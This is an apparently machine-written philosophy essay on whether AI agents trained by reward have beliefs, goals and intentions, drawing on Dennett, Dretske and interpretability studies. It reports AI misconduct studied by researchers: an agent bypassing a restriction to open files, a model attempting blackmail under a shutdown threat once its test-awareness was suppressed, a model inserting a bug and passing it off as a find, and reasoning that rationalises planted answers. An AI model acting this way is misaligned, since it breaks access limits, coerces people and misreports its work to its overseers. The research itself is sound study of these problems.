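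A model-based agent chooses by predicting what each action would lead to. If p is the chance that the gun is loaded, the agent expects a loss of 100p from refusing, so it refuses whenever p is below 5%. When the robber opens the gun to show that it is empty, p might drop from 90% to 1%, which reduces the expected loss from 90 to 1. The agent then keeps its wallet, even if it has never been rewarded for refusing.

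Even if the model-free learner could also see whether the gun is loaded, that would not be enough to help it. If it kept separate values for robberies with a visibly empty gun, it would start with no experience of them. It would have to learn by refusing to hand over its wallet, or else carry over its values from robberies with loaded guns, which are wrong for empty ones. The model-based agent can use the fact that the gun is empty straight away because its model connects bullets with getting hurt. If that model is wrong, the agent may hand over its wallet for no good reason.

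In the model-based agent, p functions as a belief and the costs function as a desire. Together they explain why refusing is reasonable, and changing either one changes the action. The two machines differ in this way whatever terms we use, though some people will still doubt that a program with three numbers in it believes anything. Psychologists can test for a similar difference in animals.

### Rats that no longer want the food

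In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for food. The rats also got another kind of food regardless of what they did. The experimenters then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, by making them ill after they ate it, and gave other rats an aversion to the free food. All the rats could then press the lever again, but without getting any food. Those averse to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

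The value update does not explain why these rats stopped pressing. The lever produced no food during the test, so they could not have learned from its taste that pressing now had a bad result. They had become ill after eating, not after pressing, so nothing had lowered the stored value of a press. The other rats had been just as ill, so feeling unwell does not explain the difference either. The natural explanation is that the rats combined two things they had learned: that pressing the lever brings this food, and that this food is disgusting.

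Adams later found that rats with much more training did not press the lever less after the same treatment. They kept working for food they no longer wanted, just as the model-free learner keeps paying robbers whose guns are empty. Reward had produced the pressing in both cases, but the pressing was at first aimed at getting the food and became a habit with enough repetition.

Whether a rat forms a habit depends on how its food is scheduled as well as on how much it is trained. When food depends on the number of presses, a rat that presses faster gets more of it. When the lever delivers food only after some time has passed, pressing faster gains the rat very little, and rats trained this way are generally more likely to form habits. Knowing only that food followed pressing is therefore not enough to predict whether the pressing will become a habit.

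*Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* (Blaisdell, 2017) reviews devaluation among several tests of goal-directed and habitual behaviour. Another test changes the connection between the action and the outcome. If food starts to arrive just as often without pressing, an animal that presses to get food has no reason to continue. This test resembles the hold-up more closely than devaluation does, because the victim gains nothing by handing over the wallet once the gun is empty.

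A rat can also fail the devaluation test without acting from habit. Work by Dickinson and Bernard Balleine suggests that rats mostly learn what a food is worth to them by eating it. A rat whose needs have changed may therefore keep pressing the lever because it has not found out that it would now dislike the food. Anyone using the test has to make sure that the rat knows this.

Skinner's students said that the pigeon turned in a circle because it expected food. They might have settled their argument with him by giving the pigeon an aversion to the grain. If it had then stopped turning before it tasted the grain again, they would have had good evidence that it expected food. If it had kept turning but refused the grain when offered it, the result would have given Skinner's side some support.

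### A learning rule and what it produces

A model-free rule does not always produce habits, because "model-free" describes only how a system learns. The training procedure does not use a model of the world to work out which actions to reinforce, but the trained network may still contain such a model.

A hypothetical delivery robot works in a town with twenty bridges, each of which may be open or closed on a given day, making 2^20, or about a million, combinations. Developers train the robot's network with the policy-gradient rule on ten thousand of these combinations, rewarding it when it arrives quickly. A network that works out where each road leads, given which bridges are open, would do better than one that stores the best route for each training combination, because the stored routes would cover less than 1% of the possible combinations. If the beginnings of such a procedure appear in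 the network and improve its deliveries, the rule will strengthen them, even though it contains no term for roads, bridges or plans.

The network might instead learn a cruder strategy, such as heading for the open bridge nearest the destination. That would work on most days, so the learning rule would strengthen it too. We therefore can't tell from the learning rule alone whether the robot plans. To find out, we need to test the robot when that bridge leads to a dead end, or look inside the network. Researchers have now done both kinds of experiment on trained systems.

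Language models can also plan in words. Sripada's example is a model that works through a small puzzle about the number of sisters in a family before it answers. When developers train such a model by reward, its written reasoning is part of its output, so rewarding a correct answer also makes that kind of reasoning more likely. Sripada argues that complex agents can deliberate and plan, and that these abilities arise from reinforcement learning.

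Eponon and colleagues are less generous, likening the way a policy settles during training to the formation of a habit. But a policy that has stopped changing can still lead to different actions as the facts change. For example, the robot would still look at the bridges each morning even if nobody trained it again.

This is a problem for the second premise of Dennett's argument, which says that a simple enough conditioning explanation shows that a being did not act on beliefs and desires. Dennett needs a simple explanation of how a network's policy now produces its behaviour. The policy-gradient rule is about as simple as an explanation can be, and in a sense it explains everything the network learned from reward, but it explains only how the network came to have its policy.

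### Dennett on why the law of effect will not go away

Dennett thought that reward learning, in some form, must be part of any account of intelligence. In *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away*, first published in 1975, he argues that economists can explain prices by assuming that buyers and sellers are fairly intelligent, but psychologists have to explain intelligence without assuming more of it inside the head. The law of effect meets this requirement in the same way as natural selection, because no part of the process has to understand why the successful actions work.

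Dennett imagines the ability to learn evolving in stages. The simplest animals inherit fixed responses and cannot change them if they turn out badly. Other animals also inherit reinforcers, which are internal events that make whatever the animal has just done more likely to happen again. He calls these animals Skinnerian creatures. They have to try an action in the world before anything can reinforce it, which is slow and can be fatal.

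An animal would do better if it could test an action without performing it. Dennett suggests that some animals have an "inner environment", something in the brain that gives feedback on possible actions. Most such arrangements would be useless or harmful, but a few would happen to favour actions that also work in the world, and evolution would keep those. The law of effect still applies, but the selection happens in the brain, before the animal acts. Dennett adds that an animal's own experience could then improve the inner environment, so that the animal learned how to learn.

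For this to work, the inner environment must select physical patterns that normally do a particular job in controlling behaviour. Dennett says we can then speak of these patterns as having meaning or content, and his examples include accurate maps, true beliefs and sound plans. So he gets from blind selection to beliefs in a few steps, without supposing that anything intelligent was there at the start. The model-based agent in the hold-up has a crude inner environment, because it doesn't have to be shot before it rejects the option of refusing someone with a loaded gun.

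Dennett also argues that all genuine learning must involve generating possibilities and testing them. A learner ends up with a new design, and the information in that design must have come from somewhere. If a programmer put it there, the system did not redesign itself. If the old design already guaranteed the new one, the system did not learn anything. The only other possibility, he thinks, is that something arbitrary turns up and the old design accepts or rejects it. He calls this argument sketchy. It fits the policy-gradient rule well, since the network produces an action partly by chance and the reward then tests it. It fits pretraining less well, because the text supplies the right continuation and the procedure calculates how to adjust the weights without trying out alternatives. Dennett could reply that the network did not redesign itself in pretraining, but he would then have to deny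 that it had genuinely learned to write.

Dennett ends the essay by considering whether the French mathematician Henri Poincaré deserved credit for ideas he formed unconsciously. Poincaré described lying awake after black coffee while ideas collided in his mind until some locked together. If an unconscious part of him was clever enough to pick out the promising combinations, that part seemed to deserve the credit more than he did. If it only tried combinations blindly, he seemed to deserve hardly any more credit. Dennett replies that this worry comes from "confusing explaining with explaining away". He argues that any good explanation of intelligence must reach parts that are not intelligent, and that the genius was Poincaré, not one of his parts. By the same reasoning, the fact that a system learned through blind selection does not show that it has no beliefs or goals.

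Dennett returns to these stages in *Kinds of Minds* (1996). He calls animals that can test actions internally "Popperian", after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that such testing "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Skinnerian creatures often survive because their first move was lucky, whereas Popperian creatures, like the hold-up victim, make first moves that are better than chance. Dennett calls the scheme "outrageously oversimplified", and it works better for classifying abilities than for classifying animals, since Adams's rats first pressed for the food and later pressed from habit.

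A Popperian creature needs information about the world, but Dennett does not think it needs a working replica of the world in its head. Airlines could train pilots in a flight simulator or give them a book about everything that might go wrong, and he says the book would be equally Popperian. Pretraining a network on human writing is a little like giving it the book, since it may process thousands of descriptions of robberies before it receives any reward. However, Dennett requires the information to be in a form that can rule out bad actions before the creature tries them. A network might correctly complete the sentence "An empty gun cannot..." and still not use that information when choosing whether to hand over a wallet to a robber with an empty gun.

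### Dretske on how reward gives a signal its meaning

The philosopher Fred Dretske holds that reward learning turns something in an animal's head into a belief. His *Explaining Behavior* (1988) uses conditioning to explain how a belief comes to affect what an animal does. In Dennett's argument against Skinner, by contrast, an explanation by conditioning threatens to replace an explanation by beliefs.

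In *Building Belief*, Stich (1990) explains the theory using a rat in a Skinner box, where pressing a bar produces food only when a light is on. Before training, some state of the rat's visual system already indicates that the light is on, roughly as smoke indicates fire, but it plays no part in making the rat press the bar. When the rat presses with the light on, it gets food, and the visual state gradually becomes a cause of pressing. This happens because the state indicates the light. If it had occurred at random, pressing when it occurred would not have reliably produced food. Dretske says that the state now has the function of indicating the light, and so represents it. Because the state also helps to control what the rat does, it is a belief, or at least a "proto-belief".

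Because the state has a function, it can be wrong. Smoke can't indicate a fire that isn't there, but a state that is supposed to indicate a light can occur when the light is off, just as a fuel gauge can read full when the tank is empty. The training also makes the state's meaning part of the explanation of the behaviour. Dretske distinguishes what triggers a movement from what set things up so that the trigger has that effect. When you press a doorbell, your finger triggers the ring, but the electrician's wiring explains why the press rings the bell and not the smoke alarm. In the rat, the past connection between the visual state and the light explains why that state now triggers that movement.

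Stich doubts that Dretske's theory can determine what the rat believes. The visual state indicates that the light is on, but it also indicates that the experimenter has closed a switch, that pressing the bar will produce a piece of Rat Chow, and that pressing it will produce food, because all of these went together in training. Dretske relies on our intuitive idea of a function to pick the right one, and Stich says that his own intuitions can't do this. He finds the same problem outside the laboratory. When a dog's owner is drunk, he fumbles with the lock and beats the dog, so the dog hides in the basement when it hears the fumbling. The dog's inner state might mean that there is a noise at the door, that the owner is drunk, or that any dog that stays upstairs will be beaten.

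The difference matters for blame. Suppose reward has given an AI agent an inner state that occurs whenever the agent meets a restricted page and helps cause it to bypass the restriction. If every restricted page in training required a password, the state might mean "this page requires a password" or "I am not allowed in here". Only an agent with the second belief is aware that it is doing something forbidden, and on Dretske's theory the training may not determine which belief the agent has. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, also argues that Dretske's attempt to explain representation by combining correlation with function fails, though he thinks the way it fails points towards a better theory.

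Even if the state clearly represents the light, it is not much of a reason. A rat that presses the bar out of habit has the same kind of learned link between the light and the bar, so it would have the proto-belief that the light is on. Yet it would still press when it no longer wanted the food. The model-free learner in the hold-up likewise has a state that indicates a robber, and it has learned to hand over the wallet because of that state. To have a reason for handing it over, the learner would also need something that connects the action with the harm it is supposed to prevent.

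Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, reports a different objection from Dennett, who asked why learning should be necessary when evolution or a designer could set up the same connection between the world, an inner state and an action. A possible answer is that without this requirement a thermostat would count as an agent, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin finds this answer simple but unsatisfying, and accepts the requirement only for the sake of argument. He also mentions that Dretske once wrote that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible because nothing artificial could be a product of learning. This was surprising, since Dretske had discussed learning in artificial networks five years earlier.

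### Butlin on which trained systems have goals

Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, meets them, yet it does not seem to be pursuing anything. During training, it gets the correct label after each guess, and the training procedure adjusts its weights accordingly. It develops an internal pattern that occurs with pictures of pandas, and the pattern causes it to answer "panda" because of that connection.

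He contrasts it with DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games from the picture on the screen and the score. DQN's actions affect what it sees next, and a move that scores nothing may be necessary for scoring later. Its learning rule therefore replaces the error r − Q with a longer one:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is now the immediate reward, Q(s, a) is the stored value of the action just taken, and Q(s′, a′) is the stored value of the best action in the situation it led to. The discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose an agent opens a page, which earns nothing, and then reads a file on it, which earns 10. Both actions start with a stored value of zero, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. After one attempt, reading the file has a stored value of 5 and opening the page still has zero. On the second attempt, the value of opening the page rises to 2.25, because reading the file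 now has a stored value. The agent will come to open the page because doing so lets it read the file.

Butlin proposes that instrumental behaviour distinguishes agents from other systems. On his view, an agent is a system that learned to produce its outputs through a process that takes account of how they affect its later inputs, and that works to increase some kind of feedback over a series of steps. DQN meets this condition, but AlexNet does not. An agent remains one after its developers stop its learning, because its actions still result from that process.

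Butlin also considers a network that learns to copy DQN's every move by being given the right answers, as AlexNet was. The copy would play just as well, but he denies that it would be an agent, because its own training ignored the results of its moves. This is hard to accept on the pattern reading, where two systems with the same behaviour have the same beliefs and desires. It would also be awkward on the structural reading if the copy had learned to look ahead to find the right moves. Butlin answers that if we consider only how a system chooses in the moment, we cannot explain the difference between AlexNet and DQN, because neither does much reasoning before it responds.

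He applied the account to language models in 2022. He argued that a model that had only been pretrained was not an agent, because its predictions during training had no effect on the text it saw next. Today's AI agents have usually been trained further with reward. They seem to meet his condition if that training includes tasks in which opening one page determines what the agent can do next, and the reward depends on how the whole task turns out.

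But a system can meet it without having mediating states. Butlin says he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal to act towards a goal rather than from habit. DQN has a goal in his sense because of how it learned, even if it would fail a devaluation test. The model-based agent in the hold-up has something that works like a belief, but if a programmer had given it the model, Butlin would not call it an agent, because it would not have learned.

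*Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* sets a higher standard, arguing that systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead may reasonably be said to act for reasons. To apply that standard to the agent that opened the Australian files, we would need to know whether it predicted what would happen if it bypassed the restriction, and whether it would have stopped if it had predicted a different outcome.

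## Evidence of beliefs and goals inside trained AI systems

Researchers can test whether a trained system predicts the results of its actions by changing its circumstances and watching what it does, or by looking for the prediction inside it. On the pattern reading, which makes belief a matter of predictable behaviour, the first method could be enough if the system copes with new situations and changed facts.

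The structural reading requires inner representations that cause the behaviour, so researchers also have to find such a representation. They then have to change it without changing the system's inputs, and check whether the system does what would make sense if the changed representation were true. This step is needed because a system can contain information it doesn't use, just as you can work out the time of day from a tree's shadow even though the tree doesn't use that information.

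Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, describe AI agents that easily count as having beliefs and goals on the pattern reading. Researchers built a simulated town inhabited by these agents. Each agent kept its observations and goals as sentences in a text file and used a language model to make plans from them. One agent's goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them all, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into its plans. Those conversations would be hard to explain without mentioning the party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that if belief and desire depend only on how a system is disposed to act, such agents have both. But the designers programmed the arrangement of goals, memories and plans, so the example provides little evidence about what training produces.

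A very simple mechanism can also produce behaviour that looks purposeful. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, cite a comparison between networks that had learned to walk by reward and a controller that only repeated a fixed rhythm. On the usual tests the controller did about as well as the networks, although it took no account of its surroundings. When the experimenters added noise to the sensors, the networks got much worse, but the controller, which didn't use the sensors, carried on as before. Cherep and colleagues recommend changing a system's surroundings to see what it does, because two systems can get the same score in very different ways.

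### Planning in a box-pushing game

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so it helps to think many moves ahead. In 2019 researchers introduced a network that learned to play Sokoban very well by a model-free method. It played even better when given extra time before moving, as one would expect of a planner, but it might instead have learned many rules of thumb that gave the same results.

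Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network of this kind and looked inside it. The network has three successive layers, each of which holds 32 numbers for every square of the grid. The researchers guessed that a planner would keep track of whether it would step onto each square and from which side, and whether it would push a box off that square and in which direction.

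They tested the guess with linear probes, which are simple formulas for reading information out of a network. For each possible answer k (up, down, left, right or never), the probe computes a score:

score(k) = w_k · g

Here g is the list of 32 numbers for a square, and w_k is a list of 32 weights that the researchers fitted using records of past games. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results to get a score. The probe predicts the answer with the highest score. These probes predicted the agent's later moves far better than probes given only the board, so the network had apparently computed something about the agent's future moves.

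The researchers drew the predictions on the board and found that they mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some games the network began with an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, and replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the routes kept improving. The researchers also give examples of the network changing its plan when walls appeared or disappeared during a game.

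None of this proves that the agent used the routes. To test this, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long route to the same result, where the agent normally took the short one. They left the board unchanged and added the weightings for "never" to the network's numbers for squares on the short route, and the weightings for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. Adding w_k to g raises the score for answer k by w_k · w_k, which is always positive, so it pushes the network towards representing that answer. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, the researchers also tried adding random numbers of similar size. They used 200 levels for walking and 200 for pushing a box.

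| Layer altered | Walking the long way: probe weightings | Walking the long way: random numbers | Pushing the long way: probe weightings | Pushing the long way: random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| Second | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| Third | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

Random numbers sometimes worked too, with widely varying success rates, so the result for pushing in the first layer is not very strong evidence on its own. The results for the third layer are much harder to explain unless the agent was using the routes. The researchers changed which future moves the network represented, and the agent made the new moves.

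The hypothetical delivery robot showed that a learning rule with no term for plans could produce a planner, and Bush and colleagues seem to have found a real one. A short explanation of how the network learned therefore doesn't show that it isn't planning now. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

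### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model writes one small piece of text at a time, so it is not obvious that it ever plans ahead. Rhyming poetry is a good test, because anyone who starts a line without a rhyme in mind may get stuck at the end. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic looked inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that candidate rhymes were active in the network at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

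Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes an experiment on a model that had written the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" inside the network, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they suppressed a feature for words that rhyme with "it", the model chose "jaguar", an animal that can be hungry but whose name doesn't rhyme.

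*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts a model as planning only if the same representation helps cause both a later word and the earlier text that prepares for it, so having the word ready is not enough. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" must write "an" before it instead of "a", and in some models removing the representation of "accountant" changes the output. The results were weaker for couplets, where models often had a rhyme ready in advance but even large ones seldom planned far ahead. *What's the Plan?* (2026) applied a simpler method to many models and found that altering their internal state beforehand could change the rhyme, so the effect is not unique to Claude.

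A later Anthropic experiment comes closer to the stricter definition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the line "The soldier marched into the night" and continued "Prepared to face the coming fight". The network already represented "fight" at the start of its line. When the researchers replaced this representation with one for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight", which shows that the planned rhyme also affected the word before it.

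### Swapping a spider for an ant

The experiment comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They wanted to find the representations that a model could put into words, even if it never does. At each layer, they measured how a small change in the network's internal state would affect its final state, from which it picks its next word. They averaged the results over a thousand pieces of text:

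J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

word scores = W J h

The internal state at the layer, h, is a long list of numbers, and h_final is the final state. W is the part of the network that turns a final state into a score for each word. The formula leaves out some rescaling. A high score means that this internal state would generally make the model more likely to write that word, now or later.

One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To answer, the model has to identify the animal as a spider and then recall how many legs spiders have. It wrote "8", and "spider" appeared among the high-scoring words in the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the strengths of "spider" and "ant", leaving everything else unchanged. For example, if the strengths were 3 for "spider" and 0.2 for "ant", they became 0.2 and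 3. The model's answer changed to "6", the number of legs on an ant.

The researchers repeated this with 50 prompts that depended on an unstated fact. The answer changed to fit the new fact in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% for the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The researchers also checked whether the representation of "ant" partly encodes "6", in which case the exchange would have inserted the answer directly. Exchanging the unstated fact took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answer itself, which suggests that the model used the fact to work out the answer.

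A belief should also combine with other beliefs. If you think you are in France, you will expect a certain language, currency and nearest capital. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in the same way for several questions, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps produced the right new answer, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength of the change. The method worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The model may handle numbers in some other way, or the method may not find its representations of them.

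A further experiment shows that a representation can be readable inside a network even when the model is not relying on it. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the network. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote good Spanish, even though "Spanish" had been just as readable inside the network during that task.

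Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond to its study of its own models in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Neel Nanda, who leads research on the insides of language models at Google DeepMind, reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights are public. He is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate steps, but he is not convinced of every detail. For some prompts in the Qwen experiments, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the unstated fact, so the check that the swapped fact did not already carry the answer may not succeed everywhere.

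### Whether written reasoning causes the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can influence the answer, because the model processes what it has already written as it generates the rest. But the model may also have reached its answer first and then written something to support it, so the text may not be an accurate record of its reasons.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues slipped wrong answers into the questions they gave models, and found that the models frequently wrote explanations that rationalised those answers. *What's the Plan?* reports that research from 2025 found the same in newer models built to reason at length, and points out that a model must already be entertaining the suggested answer before it starts to justify it. In their commentary, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache mention a related finding by Lindsey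 and colleagues that a language model's explanation of how it added two numbers has little to do with how it did the sum.

There is also evidence that writing out steps helps the model reason. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten strongest word-like representations at each point in the text, which badly damaged the model's ability to reason silently. With these suppressed, the model did much better on school mathematics problems when it could write out the steps than when it had to answer directly. The researchers think the model was writing down what it would otherwise have had to hold in its internal state.

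These findings fit together if the importance of the text depends on the task. A model can add two numbers, or adopt a suggested answer, without writing anything down. A long problem may need more successive steps than the network can carry out between one word and the next, so the later steps have to use what it wrote earlier. Even then, the answer may not depend on every sentence. One could test a sentence by editing it and seeing whether the answer changes to match.

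How much an agent is to blame depends partly on whether the text it writes gives its real reasons. Suppose an agent writes "this page is public, so I may open it" and then opens a restricted file. If the sentence guided what the agent did, the agent acted on a mistaken belief, and ignorance is sometimes an excuse. If the agent would have opened the file no matter what it wrote, the sentence does not explain why it did so, and an investigator who took the text at face value would excuse the agent on the basis of a belief that played no part in the action.

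People also give false explanations of why they acted. Dehaene and Naccache cite research on choice blindness, in which people explain choices they did not make. So a false explanation does not show that a model, or a person, has no reasons, but we need other evidence of what the reasons were.

### Preferences that change with the wording

We expect someone who wants something to say so however the question is worded, and to act on it at least sometimes. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, looked for this kind of consistency in several Claude models. They first asked each model what it would most like to talk about. The model then explored a virtual building with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. The letters in one room concerned the model's stated interests, while the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks or criticism of the model. The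 model saw a preview of every room before it chose where to go, and the researchers later added costs and rewards to see whether its choices would change.

The models' stated preferences matched their choices fairly reliably, though more so in some models and conditions than in others. On the pattern reading, this is some evidence of stable preferences. However, a habit of presenting itself in a certain way could affect both a model's statements and which letters it opens, and so produce the same match. Tagliabue and Dung have to assume that the choices reflect preferences rather than a tendency to please people or safeguards the developers added.

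The models did worse in a second experiment, which used a questionnaire about topics such as autonomy and purpose in life. Their answers generally changed when the researchers altered the questions without changing their meaning. The changes were not simply random, but we would have little reason to trust either answer from a person who claimed a strong sense of purpose and then denied it when asked in slightly different words. Psychologists have known for decades that human preferences also depend somewhat on wording. The comparison with people is weakest when no steady pattern of choices supports the answers, because then we have no consistent behavior to weigh against the inconsistency.

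Wording also affects what happens inside the models. Gurnee and colleagues asked models to copy out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as citrus fruit. Words for that subject then appeared in the network's internal state, as if the model were deliberately keeping it in mind. But merely mentioning a subject could have nearly as strong an effect. Telling a model to ignore a subject also made that subject more active than never mentioning it, much as people struggle not to think of a white bear when told not to. Some of what looks like deliberate attention may therefore just be a response to a word in the prompt.

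### What the evidence supports for each kind of system

The evidence is clearest for a tabular learner, like the one that kept handing over its wallet after the guns were empty. It stores its values in a table that anyone can read without a probe. The table contains nothing about what the robber will do, so the learner fails on the structural reading. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that some theories would credit even a simple learner with beliefs if it responded to changes around it in ways that served its goal. The tabular learner may do this in situations covered by its training, but elsewhere it is as rigid as the wasp.

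The Sokoban network is a stronger case because it represents moves before making them, revises them and acts on them. It therefore has mediating states of a kind on either reading, at least while it is playing Sokoban. There is less evidence about its goals. When Bush and colleagues changed the route, the agent still finished the puzzle, as we would expect if it was trying to get the boxes onto the targets. But they did not change the goal itself. An experiment like the one with the rats would make putting boxes on the targets worthless and test whether the agent stopped doing it before any new training. The network's plans are also only about squares and boxes, so nothing in them could amount to knowing it was harming someone.

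Language models have a much wider range of representations and can combine them to answer questions that nobody has prepared them for. This is good evidence of something like belief, at least about spiders and France. The evidence of lasting desires is weaker, because the models' reports about themselves change so easily. In their commentary, Butlin and three other philosophers and AI welfare researchers suggest that models might use these representations to weigh options against their goals, and even to reflect on those goals. They present this as a possibility that the method could help investigate.

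It is also unclear how much of this is due to reward. Gurnee and colleagues found that a model already had the same kind of working memory after pretraining, and that further training changed its contents. For example, the model began to represent the assistant's reactions to a message, such as empathy or concern about safety, while still reading it. The comparison with Skinner's pigeon is therefore misleading for language models. The pigeon's training was supposed to explain all of its turning in circles, but a language model learns much of what it can represent before it receives any reward.

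### Why a representation is not yet an intention

A word represented inside a network may stand for something the model is going to do, or only for something it has recognised. There is a similar difference between intending to post a letter and thinking about posting one. Someone who intends to post a letter will look for a postbox, try another if the first is full, and stop looking once the letter has gone, while someone who only thinks about it need not do any of this.

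Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an invented job with access to a company's email. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. Before the model had written anything, its internal state favoured words including "leverage" and "threatening". The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 trials, so taking these words as signs of an intention would have led to the wrong prediction. A person reading the same emails might well think of blackmail without intending to commit it.

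The network also represented words such as "fake" and "fictional", as if the model had noticed that the situation was a test. When the researchers suppressed these and similar words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 trials, and the share of trials in which it wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that recognising the test had helped to prevent the blackmail. Nanda is more cautious, because suppressing the words may only have stopped the model from writing them, and what it writes affects what it does next. If so, the experiment is further evidence that written reasoning can change behaviour, but weaker evidence of what the model had silently recognised.

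In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software, and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The word "fake" was active inside the network as the model wrote that it would "add" something, before it had written any word about deception. This looks more like an intention to deceive. But "fake" was also active when Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, and there the word seemed to describe the situation rather than anything the model was going to do. The method produces a list of single words, so it can't distinguish "this is fake" from "I am going to fake this".

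The planned rhyme is a better candidate for an intention, because changing it altered the words that led up to it. The planned routes in Sokoban are better still, since they guided the agent through a whole level. But to blame someone for an act, we usually need to know that they intended it under the description that makes it wrong. Oedipus intended to marry Jocasta, but he did not know she was his mother. To show that the agent in the Australian case meant to get round a restriction, researchers would need to find an internal state that represented the restriction as something the agent was not supposed to bypass, and show that changing this state changed what the agent did.

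## Whether the way a belief or goal was acquired matters

Suppose researchers found that the agent in the Australian case represented the restriction as something it was not supposed to bypass, and bypassed it anyway. Someone could still say that the agent was not to blame, because training had given it the goal it was acting on. We sometimes excuse people for this reason, for instance when a cult has brainwashed them. But parents and teachers also give people beliefs and goals, and we don't usually treat an education as an excuse. Dennett's 1973 essay *Mechanism and Responsibility* tries to explain the difference.

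### Information and short-circuits

Dennett describes a man who seems normal except that he cannot say the word "father". A psychoanalyst suggests he unconsciously hates his father, and someone else suspects he has made a bet. Then a neurosurgeon finds a tiny lesion in the speech centre of the man's brain, and both suggestions look wrong. Some philosophers took cases like this to show that once we can fully explain what caused someone's action, we can no longer say they did it for a reason or hold them responsible for it.

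Dennett disagrees. An argument is itself a cause, so the fact that a chain of causes produced someone's behaviour doesn't mean you can't argue with their reasons. An argument sets air waves moving, which vibrate the listener's eardrums and affect the brain, and it may change what the listener does next. For Dennett, the crucial question is whether something affected a person as information or by short-circuit, his word for an influence that changes behaviour without being taken in as information. If someone creeps up behind you and yells "Flinch, please!" in your ear, you will flinch, but not because they asked you to, since you would have flinched just the same if they had yelled "Stand still!"

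Deception exploits a person's ability to reason without short-circuiting it. If someone shows you a forged document and you act on it, you have reasoned from evidence in the normal way. Whether you have an excuse depends on how good the forgery was, not on whether somebody meant to deceive you. A driver who fails to stop at a junction because a storm blew away the stop sign has the same excuse.

By contrast, Dennett imagines a mad scientist who discovers that flashing the letters of the alphabet at a man at a certain speed makes him believe that Mao is God. The letters reach the man through his eyes, as a document would, but they give him no reason to believe anything about Mao. The scientist's bad intentions again don't matter, because the man would be in the same position if he had got the belief from eating tainted meat.

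### Tom's brother in Cleveland

If one belief acquired in the wrong way were enough to excuse you, nobody could ever be sure that you were responsible for anything, because an accident in your brain might have produced one of the beliefs you acted on. Dennett responds by asking what would happen to such a belief next. He imagines that someone has caused a man called Tom to believe, falsely, that he has an older brother in Cleveland, and tells three stories about him.

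In the first story, someone at a party asks Tom whether he is an only child, and he replies that he has an older brother in Cleveland. When they ask for the brother's name, Tom is baffled. He can't recall a face or anything the two of them did together, and he clearly remembers growing up as an only child. The belief disappears almost as soon as he notices it.

In the second story, Tom says that his brother is called Sam and talks about their childhood. Whoever did this to him has given him many false beliefs that support one another, and has removed true ones that would have conflicted with them. He may go a long time without coming across anything that doesn't fit.

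In the third story, Tom insists that he has a brother but can't answer any questions about him. He agrees that he is an only child and still says that he has a brother. No evidence changes his mind.

Suppose that Tom breaks into a house in Cleveland because he wrongly thinks it belongs to his brother. For Dennett, whether Tom is responsible depends on how well he can still reason. If a moment's thought would have corrected the belief, he is responsible, because we expect a rational person to check the relevant beliefs before doing something important. If the belief came from a fraud, he has an excuse only if a reasonable person taking normal care would not have discovered it. Otherwise he is responsible, even though he did not choose the belief. If his reason is so badly damaged that nobody could talk him out of the belief, he is not responsible.

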